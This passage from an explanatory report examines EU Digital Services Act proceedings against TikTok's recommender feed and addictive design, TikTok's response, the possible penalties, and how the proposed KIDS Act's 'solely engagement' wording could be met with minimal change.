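TikTok already offers a non-personalised feed under the DSA, but an official said only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to Világgazdaság. Some people probably don't know about it and others prefer the personalised one. Any change meant to protect most users therefore has to apply to the default feed.

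### How much similar content is too much

Isola found that TikTok's assessment gives no figure for how much repetition its dispersion measures allow. The company wrote only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The Commission objects that TikTok's measures don't reduce similar content enough, but its stated reasoning gives no figure for what would be enough.

The Commission may not need a numerical limit to prove a breach. An official described rabbit holes as chains of "hundreds or even thousands of videos of the same kind of content". If that is too many by any reasonable standard, the Commission can prove its case without deciding whether 20 would be acceptable. TikTok's engineers do have to choose a limit, because their software has to interrupt a chain after some number of videos.

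They also have to choose what to count. Suppose Ana and Ben each see 1,000 videos. Ana gets 200 about weight loss, spread evenly, and Ben gets 100, all in a row. A limit of 15% on the subject's share would flag only Ana's feed, while a limit of ten such videos in a row would flag only Ben's. Psychologists would have to judge which feed does more harm, and the answer may be different for someone with an eating disorder.

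Isola argues that a measure's effectiveness under Article 35 should depend on whether it reduces how often, and for how long, people get recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. TikTok could report such a reduction even before anyone agreed on a limit.

### The February findings on addictive design

The European Commission had already issued preliminary findings on TikTok's "addictive design" in February. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features concerned as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. Computer Weekly reports that the Commission worried these features put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender.

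The February case is mainly about how features keep people in the app, while the November case is about what the feed shows them. Someone who watches varied cooking videos for five hours a day has the first problem. A teenager who watches for 20 minutes a day and sees only dieting videos has the second, and a screen-time break or removing infinite scroll would do little to help. The cases overlap because personalisation contributes to both problems.

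They also differ in how easily an assessor can check them. Anyone with a phone can see whether infinite scroll is off, but it is harder to judge whether a break is "effective". The Commission preliminarily found TikTok's existing time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings on the safety of minors' accounts. According to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), these concern who can see minors' posts, and they cover a setting that lets TikTok recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

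### TikTok's reply and the next steps

A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent how the platform is built and how seriously the company takes safety, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In February, it had called the findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless".

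TikTok could support the statement about control by using its logs to measure how often a subject comes back after people press "not interested". The spokesperson did not say which of the Commission's claims about the platform's architecture are wrong.

The findings were still preliminary on 24 November, when Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reviewed the case. The Commission opened the proceedings in February 2024 and, by Politico's count, has now accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules without fining it. TikTok can reply in writing and offer changes that might avert a penalty. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. After the February findings, Isola said earlier cases had taken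 a year or more, as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

### Engagement signals in the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The Commission published the proposal on 17 September, before the November findings.

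The reported wording restricts only ranking that relies "solely" on engagement, so giving another signal a tiny weight could be enough to comply. Suppose a ranking formula gives 99% of the weight to predicted engagement and 1% to what a child has asked to see, with both scored from 0 to 1. A video with an engagement score of 0.9 that the child has not asked for gets 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. A video with an engagement score of 0.8 that fully matches the child's request gets 0.792 + 0.01 = 0.802, so it ranks lower, as it would on engagement alone. Unless the final law sets a minimum influence for other signals, an assessor could confirm compliance without finding any change in what children see. The reported wording would also still allow viewing time as one of several signals, although the Commission wants TikTok to disable that signal.

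Other provisions would let children reset their recommendations and choose a feed that doesn't use profiling, according to Sheppard's *The EU Proposes Children’s Online Safety Rules In EU KIDS Act* (2026). The largest platforms would have to prove compliance through independent audits. A platform that passed could still breach the DSA's wider duty to protect minors, as National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* points out.

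The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Mondaq's *The EU’s KIDS Act* notes that the rules may change during this process. If both institutions adopt the proposal, most of its rules will apply six months after it enters into force.
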